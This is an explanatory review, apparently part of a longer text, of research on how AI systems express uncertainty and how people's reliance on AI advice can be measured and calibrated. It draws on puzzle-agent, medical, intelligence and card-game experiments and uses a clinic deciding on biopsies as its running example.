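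GPT-4.1 placed the right piece 53% of the time, but the probability it gave its choice averaged 97%. When Poelitz and colleagues asked it separately to spread its belief over all the pieces, its confidence averaged 55%, much closer to its accuracy. The two measures were about equally good at ranking right placements above wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.64.

The models' stated belief became more spread out as instructions became vaguer, but it barely spread when the researchers added look-alike pieces, even though errors rose sharply. The models often moved their confidence from the right piece to a single look-alike. An agent that asks only when its belief is spread out would therefore miss many of these errors.

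The models seldom asked for clarification. GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-5 asked more often on turns where the AI in the original recordings had chosen the wrong piece (22%) than on turns where it had chosen correctly (11%). With the payoffs from the booking example, an agent that is right 53% of the time should ask about every instruction unless it can identify the easy ones. A misplaced puzzle piece is easier to fix than a wrong booking, but GPT-4.1 would still ask much too rarely even if a mistake did no more harm than a correct placement did good.

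If the AI does not ask, the person has to catch its mistakes. Poelitz and colleagues showed recorded turns to 210 people, who judged whether the AI had placed the right piece and said what they would do next. The AI's original messages often just repeated the instruction. Other versions added a precise description of the chosen piece, either alone or with an expression of doubt. The researchers added doubt either to about half of the turns they knew were wrong or wherever the model's belief was spread out. One group saw the board itself.

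The last column of the table applies these acceptance rates to the booking example. The agent is 80% sure and shows its plan before acting. A booking the doctor does not accept is worth nothing. Acting at once would be worth 4.0.

| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Value of showing the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 3.2 |
| With a description | 79% | 57% | 4.0 |
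| With a description and doubt on known errors | 74% | 36% | 4.4 |
| With a description and doubt from the model's belief | 60% | 50% | 2.8 |
| Original message and the board | 65% | 30% | 4.0 |

A doctor who caught every mistake and accepted every right booking would make the plan worth 8, but none of these groups came close. With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones, and showing the plan was worse than acting at once. The figures probably understate the value of showing the plan, because some people who did not accept a move wanted to ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction, which could have led to the right action. The participants also judged recordings, so they could not correct a mistake.

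People were worse at telling right moves from wrong ones when the description came with expressions of doubt based on the model's belief than when they saw the description alone. But on the turns in this study, that belief had an AUROC of 0.5, so the warnings were no better targeted than random ones, and a more informative signal might have helped.

Even without any estimate of doubt, the description reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points and left acceptance of right ones almost unchanged. A booking agent can also describe what it did, for example by replying "Booked Eva Novak, born 4 May 1961, for Tuesday at 10". The doctor can then check that the agent booked the right patient, even if it has not detected that there are two Mrs Novaks.

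## Showing uncertainty to the person who decides

When a doctor opens the case of a patient with a lesion on the shoulder, the screen could show the model's estimate as "30% chance of cancer", "unlikely to be malignant", "mole or melanoma" or "low confidence, blurred photograph". All four could be accurate, but a doctor may respond to them differently. The clinic orders a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer exceeds 20%, so this patient needs one, but "unlikely to be malignant" sounds like a reason to send the patient home.

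Designers have little agreed guidance on which form to use. *CURE2026*, a workshop outline by Gajcin, Jeromela and colleagues (2026), states that there is still no consensus on guidelines for communicating uncertainty.

### Standard phrases and their readers

In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

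Agencies now publish fixed scales. British analysts use the Probability Yardstick, and American analysts follow a 2015 directive, ICD 203. The last column of the table gives the average probability that people assign to each phrase or its nearest equivalent, from a collection by Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*

| UK phrase | UK range | Nearest US phrase | US range | Average reading |
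|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Remote | 1–5% | 7% ("remote") |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% | 12% ("very unlikely") |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% | 20% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% | 50% ("reasonably possible") |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely or probable | 55–80% | 66% and 68% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% | 85% ("very likely") |
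| Almost certain | 95–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% | 92% |

Most of the averages fall inside the official ranges, but the average for "unlikely" does not. A British analyst who thinks the chance is 30% would write "unlikely", and the average reader would take that to mean 20%, which is the clinic's cutoff.

Averages also hide how much readers differ. In a 1982 study that Duan and colleagues drew on, the middle half of readers put "likely" between 55% and 85%. Publishing a scale doesn't solve this, because readers may not look it up. David Budescu and colleagues tested phrases from climate reports in 24 countries and found that people read them as closer to 50% than the authors intended. Printing the numerical range next to the phrase brought readers closer to the official meaning.

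A probability phrase also doesn't show how much evidence supports it, so British analysts add a separate Analytical Confidence Rating. A report that included both could distinguish between the two models that each gave a 50% chance of malignancy, one based on a thousand similar lesions and the other on none.

### When a language model chooses the words

A language model can also write "likely" or "almost certain", but it may not use these words as people do. Duan and colleagues pooled human ratings of 115 phrases from the psychology literature, averaging 336 ratings per phrase. The values run from 0 for "impossible" to 0.99 for "definite". Pooling produced some odd results, such as a lower value for "absolutely certain" (0.92) than for "certain" (0.96), probably because the two figures come from different sets of studies.

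They then asked several models to answer questions using phrases from the list and converted the phrases to numbers with the human table. For seven of eight combinations of model and question set, these numbers separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. The exception was GPT-4o on school maths problems, where the AUROC was 0.41, meaning its wording tended to be slightly more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

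The proposed remedy, a method called VOCAL, fits a new table of phrase values to each model. An answer whose phrases have an average value of c adds −log(c) to the total loss if it is right and −log(1 − c) if it is wrong. The software looks for the values that minimise this total. If ten answers contained only "probably" and seven of them were right, the best value for "probably" would be 0.7. Because many phrases are rare, the method also penalises giving different values to phrases with similar spellings. This is risky because words such as "likely" and "unlikely" have similar spellings but opposite meanings.

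The table shows some of the fitted values for GPT-4o on school science questions.

| Phrase | Human average | Fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Confident | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |

A doctor would probably read "very likely" as stronger than "I think", but in these answers "very likely" was the weaker sign of correctness. The exact values are less reliable. The value of 0 for "likely", for example, almost certainly doesn't mean that GPT-4o was wrong every time it used the word. The training set had only 300 questions from each source, and many answers combine several phrases, so the fit can give one phrase an extreme value to offset another's.

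The fitted table works better as a ranking. It raised the AUROC on the maths problems from 0.41 to about 0.6 and reached 0.70 on the science questions. Tables fitted to one model and applied to another scored between 0.60 and 0.72 on the same questions, so the models use the phrases in broadly similar ways. But all the models chose from a list of phrases in the prompt, and a chatbot that words its own answers may behave differently.

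It would be safer for the clinic's software to take the model's phrase as an input and show the doctor how often answers with that phrase have been right. "Very likely (32 of the last 50 such answers were right)" leaves less to interpretation than "very likely" alone.

Whether doubt is expressed in the first person can matter too. For the 2024 paper *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system's answers began with first-person doubt, as in the title, participants agreed with it less and answered more accurately, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

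### What people think a confidence figure means

Percentages are less vague than "likely", but only if people know what they measure. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users, who interpreted a confidence percentage in several incompatible ways. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its answer, so the user didn't need to. Several people switched interpretations during the same interview.

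The researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. It came with a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent confidence bubble, source icons, sources with a sentence about how much they agreed, or none of these.

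On a five-point scale, people rated answers shown with high confidence 0.15 points more accurate than answers shown with low confidence. They also rated right answers 0.15 points more accurate than wrong ones, so the displayed confidence affected their ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. Most interviewees had said they preferred percentages, but labels produced the most initial trust and percentages the least, though the difference was small.

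The type of indicator stopped mattering once participants learned whether the answer was right, but trust still fell more among those who had seen high confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that understating confidence may be safer than overstating it. That would be a poor rule for the clinic, because understating a 30% chance of cancer as 15% would lead a clinician to cancel a biopsy.

The experiment shows how confidence indicators change impressions, but not whether they help people catch mistakes. High and low confidence labels appeared with right and wrong answers alike, so participants could not have used them to tell which answers were right. Participants also did not have to act on the answer.

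### One score, or one for every word

A single score for a long answer cannot show that one sentence is sound and the next is wrong. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether finer scores help. They asked 192 Americans, nearly all with university degrees and none in medical jobs, eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Each question came with a fixed answer from GPT-4o-mini, and four of these answers were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answer or search the web.

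The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups of 48. The first group saw no information about uncertainty. The second saw a bar showing one percentage for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The fourth saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red, and could adjust how uncertain a word had to be before it was shaded.

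| Display | Agreed with right AI answers | Agreed with wrong AI answers | Own accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 83% | 52% | 66% | 4.25 |
| One score | 77% | 55% | 62% | 4.09 |
| Score for each step | 82% | 52% | 65% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 65% | 4.16 |

Shading words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Agreement rose about equally for right and wrong answers, so the extra right answers and extra mistakes cancelled out, possibly because a few red words make the unshaded ones look verified. Some participants found the shading a useful guide to what to check, but others called it "visual noise".

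Uncertainty scores for each step did not change agreement, but they reduced outside checking. Participants clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without scores, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. With step scores, people searched more often when the AI was wrong (34% of questions) than when it was right (16%), while the group without scores showed no clear difference, but accuracy did not improve. The step scores and the single score both made people less confident in their own answers.

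All the differences in accuracy could have been due to chance. The questions were hard enough that checking did not always help, and one participant who reported searching the web carefully got only half of them right. A dermatologist who can examine the patient is better able to act on a sign of uncertainty than a layperson with a search engine.

The displays also differed in more than their level of detail. The shading came from the probabilities of individual words, while the other two displays used percentages that the model stated when asked, and these two kinds of score can measure different things. Each display had its own layout. Villavicencio and colleagues defend these differences because real systems use different methods at each level, but the results apply to these three displays, and another form of word-level marking might do better. The scores were also uncorrected, and models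 of this kind are often confident when wrong.

### Ranking the doubts

Another approach is to keep the fine detail but show people where to start. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) describes a system that does this for long answers. It highlights doubtful words, sentences and passages, along with statements that seem to conflict, and lists them with the most doubtful first. Clicking one opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests a next step, such as a web search.

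The ranking matters because checking takes time. Suppose a summary of a patient's history contains 40 statements, four of them wrong, and the software marks 12 as doubtful, including three of the wrong ones. A doctor who has time to check five of the 12 and picks them at random will find 1.25 errors on average. If the ranking puts the three errors in the top five, a doctor who checks those five will find all three.

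In a test of U-Lens, 18 students and other young adults each verified two AI-written texts. They used U-Lens for one text, and for the other they saw only a label rating the support for each sentence as low, medium or high. They were allowed five checks per text and had to prepare each text for a teammate.

| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on statements that were correct, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
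| Right judgements after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0–5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

The higher share of right judgements could be due to chance, but the other three differences are statistically significant. Participants also found the task less mentally demanding with U-Lens. Both versions scored sentences by the same method, so better confidence scores cannot explain the whole gain. The organisation of the display probably explains much of it, though U-Lens also searched for conflicts between statements, which the labels could not show.

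The system did not replace reading, and six participants worried that it fragmented their attention or led them to neglect unmarked text. The researchers also left out texts that were nearly free of errors. In a more accurate text, a larger share of the highlighted statements would be correct, so users would waste more checks.

### A list or a single answer

In the invented example of conformal prediction, the clinic's model could list "mole, melanoma" instead of naming only the more probable diagnosis. A longer list signals doubt and gives the doctor alternatives to rule out. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered trial that tested whether people benefit from both features.

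Participants recognised objects photographed from awkward angles, named the emotion in online comments, or classified names in sentences. They worked either without help, with a list that always had three options, or with a conformal list whose length varied. The researchers tuned the two kinds of list to contain the right answer at about the same rate. Neither list showed which option the model rated most likely.

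| Task | Model's first choice right | Three-option list contains the answer | Conformal list contains the answer | Average length of conformal list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

People were more accurate with conformal lists than with fixed ones on all three tasks, but lists did not always make them faster. The trial is good evidence for letting the length of the list vary. It does not show that a list beats a single answer, because no group saw only the model's first choice. For names, that choice was right 91% of the time, and an unordered list of three does not show which answer the model ranked first.

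Another 2024 experiment, by Dongping Zhang, Jessica Hullman and colleagues, did include a group that saw only the model's top answer. On easy images, conformal lists were no better than the top answer alone, and sometimes worse. They had some advantage on images unlike the model's training data, especially when the lists were short. The reason may be that extra options on an easy image mostly give people a chance to reject the right answer.

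Lists can also help more with some groups than with others. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell and other colleagues found that guaranteeing the same coverage for every group widened the differences between groups in how much the lists improved people's accuracy. The model needs longer lists to reach the same coverage for groups where it is weak, and longer lists are less helpful. Giving each group lists of similar length reduced the gap. A clinic that sets separate cutoffs so that its lists cover malignant lesions as often as benign ones should therefore also check how long the lists become.

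When lists contain the right diagnosis for 90% of patients overall, a doctor may also wrongly assume that a list containing only "mole" is 90% certain. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients get one diagnosis and 40 get two, and that every two-item list contains the right diagnosis. To reach 90% overall, the one-item lists need to be right for only 50 of the 60 patients, or 83%. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) points out that the method gives no guarantee for one-item lists, although in practice they are often more accurate than other lists.

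The number of past cases used to calibrate the list also matters. Nine are enough to meet the formula for a 90% guarantee, but 13% of clinics that used nine would get lists that are right less than 80% of the time. With 99 cases, fewer than 1% of clinics would. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that inexperienced clinicians may use too few cases because the usual guarantee holds for any number.

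Because the results are so mixed, *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) advises against drawing general conclusions from any single experiment about which coverage rate or algorithm suits people best. It also suggests that decision makers may care less about coverage than the theory assumes. A doctor might prefer short lists that contain the right diagnosis 85% of the time to long ones that contain it 95% of the time, particularly if a biopsy will confirm which diagnosis is correct.

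### How much to show, and when

Senior officials have even less time than doctors to interpret a display. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines how to tell them about doubt in intelligence produced with AI. Two parts of British intelligence commissioned the study from CETaS, the security centre of the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, mostly analysts and officials, and ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to fictional AI findings about a threat to an election.

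The officials questioned the AI's findings much more closely than they would other sources. They trusted it more to detect that something had happened than to explain why, and wanted confirmation from sources they could interpret. Their technical knowledge varied so much that the experts dominated parts of the discussion. One official said afterwards, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

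Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend presenting uncertainty in layers. Analysts would first reduce the technical measurements to the model's accuracy and its consistency over time, then combine those into one confidence rating. That rating would help determine which Yardstick phrase the report uses. Officials could ask for the details, and experts could give them short briefings before major decisions.

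A single rating is easy to read but can hide an important difference. A model that is right 85% of the time every month and one that varies between 70% and 100% can have the same average, but officials only need to ask about this month's accuracy for the second. Keeping the details one click away is a reasonable compromise if somebody looks at them. The exercise is better evidence of what officials want than of what works, because it did not compare displays or measure whether officials decided well.

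Chatbot users ask for something similar. In the 12 interviews that preceded U-Lens, participants wanted to see the most doubtful parts first and the rest on request. One suggested showing only parts with confidence below 30% or 40%. But a fixed threshold doesn't account for the decision being made. At the clinic, a range of 1% to 5% for a lesion needs no warning because the whole range is below the 20% cutoff, while a range of 15% to 30% needs one because the doctor's choice depends on which side of the cutoff the true value is on.

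The system can withhold the model's figure until the doctor has recorded a first view, but it should show a warning immediately if the photograph is too blurred to use, so that another can be taken while the patient is still there.

### Giving the reason for doubt

A doctor can do more with a specific reason for doubt, such as "the photograph is blurred along one edge", than with a general warning of "low confidence". Seventeen of the 18 U-Lens participants said its cards helped them see what was at issue, and ten said the cards helped them decide what to ask or look for. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed also wanted to know what a confidence figure was based on. In the puzzle experiment described earlier, a plain description of the piece the AI had chosen helped people reject wrong moves, even without an estimate of doubt.

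Reasons take time to read, and eight U-Lens participants found the cards too long or repetitive. One cared mainly about why the system had flagged the statement. Reasons can also discourage checking. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, the display that explained the most, a step-by-step diagram, led people to consult fewer outside sources. Some participants said they had not checked because the AI seemed to have covered everything.

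Both findings suggest that the reason should be short and should point to evidence outside the system. A doctor can check a reason such as "The record of an earlier melanoma comes from one letter; call the hospital to confirm," but a paragraph weighing the model's own arguments mostly adds more of the model's output to read.

### Choosing a display

A clinic could work through the choices in this order. The evidence for some steps is much weaker than for others, and most of it comes from online participants.

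1. **Start with the decision.** Show doubt prominently when it could change what the doctor does, and keep the rest available on request. This follows from the logic of the decision and matches what users say they want, but none of the experiments above tested it directly.

2. **Use a number and say what it counts.** "About 3 in 10 lesions like this one are malignant" leaves less room for misreading than "30% confidence". If the clinic must use a standard phrase, put its range beside it. The evidence that readers disagree about phrases, and that adding ranges helps, is strong. The evidence that numbers lead to better decisions with AI is weak.

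3. **Replace the model's own phrases with its track record.** There is moderate evidence that models use probability phrases differently from people. A fitted translation table needs testing on the clinic's own cases, because the published values come from exam-style questions and small samples.

4. **Give a short answer one score, and a long text a ranked list of points to check.** The support for ranking is promising but comes from 18 people. The warning against shading words comes from a larger experiment that has yet to be repeated with doctors or with better confidence scores.

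5. **Offer a list when the doctor can rule out some of the options, and mark the model's first choice.** The evidence that lists should vary in length is fairly good. The evidence that they beat a single answer is mixed, and marking the first choice is a reasonable guess that these trials did not test.

6. **Give a brief reason and a way to check it.** This rests mainly on interviews and two small or indirect experiments. The risk that explanations replace checking has support from one controlled experiment.

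7. **Try the display on cases where the model is wrong.** Several of the displays above changed how people felt about the AI without improving their answers, and good calibration alone would not guarantee better decisions either. A satisfaction survey would miss this, so the clinic should include known errors and count how many its doctors catch.

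## Testing whether people's reliance matches the system's reliability

A doctor may like the display of a clinic's image model, say they trust the model, and still follow its advice on patients it gets wrong. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is the observable act of following advice. A doctor who distrusts the model may follow it anyway because twenty people are waiting, and another may trust it mainly because it tends to agree with them.

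Much of the vocabulary comes from a 2004 paper on trust in automation by John Lee and Katrina See. They called trust calibrated when it matches what a system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads people to ignore a system that could help them. They also wanted trust to have good resolution, meaning that it rises and falls with the system's ability, as a discriminating confidence signal does. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) uses "trust calibration" for the process of adjusting one's trust to match how trustworthy the AI is.

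More recent experiments tend to measure what people do with each piece of advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that used objective measures of appropriate reliance and found little agreement on which measure to use.

### What agreement rates and trust ratings miss

Suppose the model judges 100 lesions as malignant or benign and is right on 80. A doctor follows 90% of its right answers and rejects 40% of its wrong ones. Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one means giving the right one. The doctor therefore gets 72 + 8 = 80 right, no better than the model alone. If the doctor rejected 60% of the wrong answers, the score would rise to 72 + 12 = 84.

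In general, let a be the model's accuracy, f the share of right advice that the person follows and r the share of wrong advice that the person rejects. Then

team accuracy = a·f + (1 − a)·r

and the team beats the model only if r is greater than a(1 − f)/(1 − a). For the doctor above, that threshold is 40%. If the model were right 95% of the time, a doctor who still rejected one right answer in ten would lose 9.5 right answers per hundred and could recover at most five, so the team could not match the model.

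An agreement rate does not show any of this. Suppose the doctor alone would be right on 56 of the 80 lesions that the model gets right and 14 of the 20 that it gets wrong, or 70 in total. The table compares the two levels of skill at rejecting wrong advice, assuming that the doctor never changes a first answer that matches the model's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the first four measures.

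| Measure | Rejects 8 of 20 wrong answers | Rejects 12 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction: final answers that match the model's | 84% | 80% |
| Switch fraction: disagreements in which the doctor switches | 22 of 38 (58%) | 18 of 38 (47%) |
| Relative AI reliance: wrong first answers corrected by right advice | 16 of 24 (67%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |
| Relative self-reliance: right first answers kept against wrong advice | 8 of 14 (57%) | 12 of 14 (86%) |
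| Final answers that are right | 80 | 84 |

The better doctor agrees with the model less often. In both columns, the doctor had already reached 62 of the matching answers before seeing the model's advice. A doctor who agrees with the model 84% of the time could have any score from 64 to 96, depending on which of the model's answers they accept.

A trust questionnaire is even less informative, because one rating for the whole system does not show which lesions the doctor got right. Raees and Papangelis point out that people can report high trust in a system that agrees with them and still not rely on it appropriately. Twenty of the 22 experiments collected ratings such as trust or confidence alongside their objective measures.

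The two relative measures also have drawbacks. They require people to give a first answer before seeing the advice, which can change how they use it. If a clinic tests its doctors this way but shows them the model's answer immediately in daily work, the doctors may follow more wrong advice than the test suggested. The measures also leave out the six lesions that the doctor and the model both got wrong from the start. A simpler measure of over-reliance, the share of wrong advice that matches the final answer, includes these lesions, although the advice did not cause those mistakes.

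Doctors also sometimes have no way to tell that advice is wrong. Following it may then be the most sensible choice, yet doing so still lowers the doctor's relative self-reliance. It is therefore fairer to compare the doctor's score with what a careful person could have achieved with the same information than with a perfect score.

### Why better-calibrated scores may not help

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) found that exaggerated probabilities could work better than accurate ones for people who misjudge when to follow advice. The study used four tasks of 32 questions each: identifying the period of a painting, identifying a city from a photograph, spotting sarcasm, and guessing whether someone earned more than a certain income. Participants gave an answer and their confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale,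 and could then change their response.

The researchers used data from an earlier round of the experiment to model how people respond to advice. People changed their response only about half of the time, so the model first predicted whether someone would react at all and then by how much. The researchers used this model to find a better way of displaying confidence. Their formula multiplies the log-odds of the advice by one number and moves them away from zero by another, without changing which answer the advice favours.

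They then randomly gave new participants either the original or the exaggerated advice, with 50 people per task. In the United States, exaggeration raised final accuracy on nearly all tasks. When two of the tasks were repeated in Britain, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

The method may have helped simply because it made people follow the advice more. People alone were right 64% to 73% of the time and the advice was right 78% to 90% of the time, so almost anything with that effect would have helped. The "AI" advice was the average of earlier participants' answers. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts or long-term use, and they say the method is unsuitable for practice because it can mislead users.

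This could do serious harm in the clinic. If the formula moved the log-odds away from zero by 1 without multiplying them, a 60% chance of cancer would become 80%, but a 30% chance would become 14%. The patient with the spot on one shoulder would then fall below the 20% cutoff for a biopsy.

Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, tested calibrated AI confidence scores in skin cancer diagnosis. Fifty people without medical training judged 15 photographs, three of which showed melanoma, before and after seeing an AI's answer. One group saw no confidence score, a second saw the AI's raw confidence, and a third saw a calibrated percentage. A fourth saw the calibrated figure as a frequency, for example that 51 of 72 similar images the AI called benign would be benign. The AI was right on 12 of the 15 images (80%), and its confidence averaged 88% before calibration and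 80% afterwards.

Participants were right 53% of the time alone and 67% with the AI, which was itself right 80% of the time. When participants first answered correctly and the AI then gave wrong advice, they switched to the wrong answer in 44% of cases with no score, 50% with raw confidence, 61% with calibrated percentages and 57% with frequencies. With only about a dozen people per group and three AI errors, these differences could easily be due to chance, so the study cannot rule out a moderate benefit from calibration. The raw and calibrated confidence figures also differed by only about eight points per image.

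Frequencies did have some effect. Only people in the frequency group switched more often when the AI was more confident, and only they did not become surer of a mistake when the AI made the same one. But this did not protect them from wrong advice.

Across the study, participants switched to the AI's answer about equally often whether it was right or wrong. They switched in 154 of the 289 disagreements in which the AI was right and in 46 of the 86 in which it was wrong, or 53% in each case. Deciding each disagreement by coin toss would have given almost the same final accuracy. Yet the participants knew something useful, because most of them had initially been right on two of the three images that the AI got wrong.

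### Confidence that fits the person's own

Calibrated confidence may fall short because it is right only on average, across cases in which the person's own confidence varies widely. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, formalize this explanation. They assume that a rational person becomes more willing to act as either the AI's confidence or their own rises. They prove that in some situations no such person can make the best decisions, even if the AI is perfectly calibrated.

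An invented set of 400 lesions shows how. The cells give the number that are malignant.

| Model's estimate | Doctor not worried | Doctor worried | All lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 60 of 200 |
| 40% | 10 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 80 of 200 |

The model is calibrated, and the doctor's worry is informative. But when the doctor is not worried, a higher model estimate goes with a lower chance of cancer. This could happen if many of the lesions that the model rates at 40% look alarming in a photograph but feel harmless to the touch.

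With a 20% cutoff, the unworried doctor should order a biopsy when the estimate is 30% but not when it is 40%. Few people would think of this rule, and it would look absurd on the screen. With the clinic's usual weights of 4 for a missed cancer and 1 for an unnecessary biopsy, the rule's weighted errors total 115 for the 200 patients about whom the doctor is not worried, compared with 140 for the best rule that never becomes less cautious as the estimate rises.

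Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call an AI's confidence human-aligned if this reversal never happens. Writing h for the person's confidence and b for the AI's, they require

Pr(malignant | h, b) ≤ Pr(malignant | h′, b′)

whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′. One way to achieve this is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the model separately for each level of the person's confidence. The doctor would record "worried" or "not worried" first, and the screen would then show 25%, 35%, 10% or 70%. A simple cutoff would work again. But the doctor should not then adjust the figure for the same worry, which it already includes.

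To see whether alignment matters in practice, they reanalysed 15,063 answers that 471 people had given to the questions about paintings, cities, sarcasm and income. People with advice did better than the AI alone only on the cities task, where alignment was best. This is weak evidence because the four tasks differ in many other ways, so Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, ran an experiment with 703 people.

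Participants played 24 rounds of a card game. In each round they saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw the AI's confidence and could change their guess. The AI was equally well calibrated in the three main groups, but the researchers varied its alignment by biasing which cards participants saw.

When participants started with the worse guess, those in the better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end with the better one. However, the groups had seen different evidence, so alignment may not explain the whole difference. A fourth group saw the same sort of cards as the worst-aligned group, but the researchers used multicalibration to realign the confidence figures it received. This raised the share of best final guesses by only about two percentage points. Realignment had reduced the largest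 alignment error only from 0.20 to 0.12, so a more thorough correction might do more.

Alignment could also make a system easier to learn. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, studied how much a person loses while working out when to follow the AI. They measure this by regret, the total shortfall compared with someone who knew the best rule from the start. With H levels of human confidence, B levels of AI confidence and T cases, regret in the worst situations grows at least as fast as

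√(H × B × T)

With perfect alignment, a simple learning method keeps it to the order of √(H × T × log T), which no longer depends on B. A doctor with three levels of worry who uses a model with ten levels of confidence then has to find only three cutoffs, one for each level of worry, instead of learning about 30 combinations. But the proof assumes that the person learns the outcome of every case, which the clinic's doctors do not.

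The theory gives a convincing reason why ordinary calibration may not be enough, but the measured benefit of correcting this shortfall is still small and comes from a card game.

### Explanations and the AI's mistakes

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations help people recognise bad advice. They noticed that earlier studies that favoured explanations had used AI systems that performed much better than the people they advised. In one study on predicting dangerously low blood oxygen, the AUROC was 0.66 for people alone, 0.78 for people with the AI and 0.81 for the AI alone. Such studies had found that explanations moved people closer to the AI's performance, but had not shown that people added anything to it.

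They therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In the experiments, 1,626 crowd workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. They learned after each answer whether it was right, and those judging reviews earned a bonus if they beat the AI's accuracy by a clear margin.

People who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence were more accurate than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, the AI alone 84%, and people working with the AI 89%. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve the team's accuracy on any task. On beer reviews and logic questions, highlighting or explaining the reasons for the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These two effects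 nearly cancelled out, so they would not have been visible in overall accuracy.

Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less with its doubtful answers but did not become more accurate overall. On a logic question with four options, someone who rejects the AI's answer still has three to choose from.

### How often teams beat their best member

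*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, the paper used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points.

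On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). When people were better than the AI, teams did better than people alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, teams did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

In one study, people identifying birds in photographs were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI again 73% and the team 69%, below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. Another reason, which follows from the formula for team accuracy, is that a person has less to gain and more to lose by rejecting a stronger model's advice.

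Teams showed a loss of 0.27 on tasks where people chose among fixed options and a gain of 0.19 on tasks where they created something, such as text or images, though the gain could be due to chance. Neither explanations nor displayed confidence made a significant difference. Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor forecast for any one clinic. The comparison is also slightly unfair to teams when the person and the AI have similar scores, because whichever scored higher may have been lucky.

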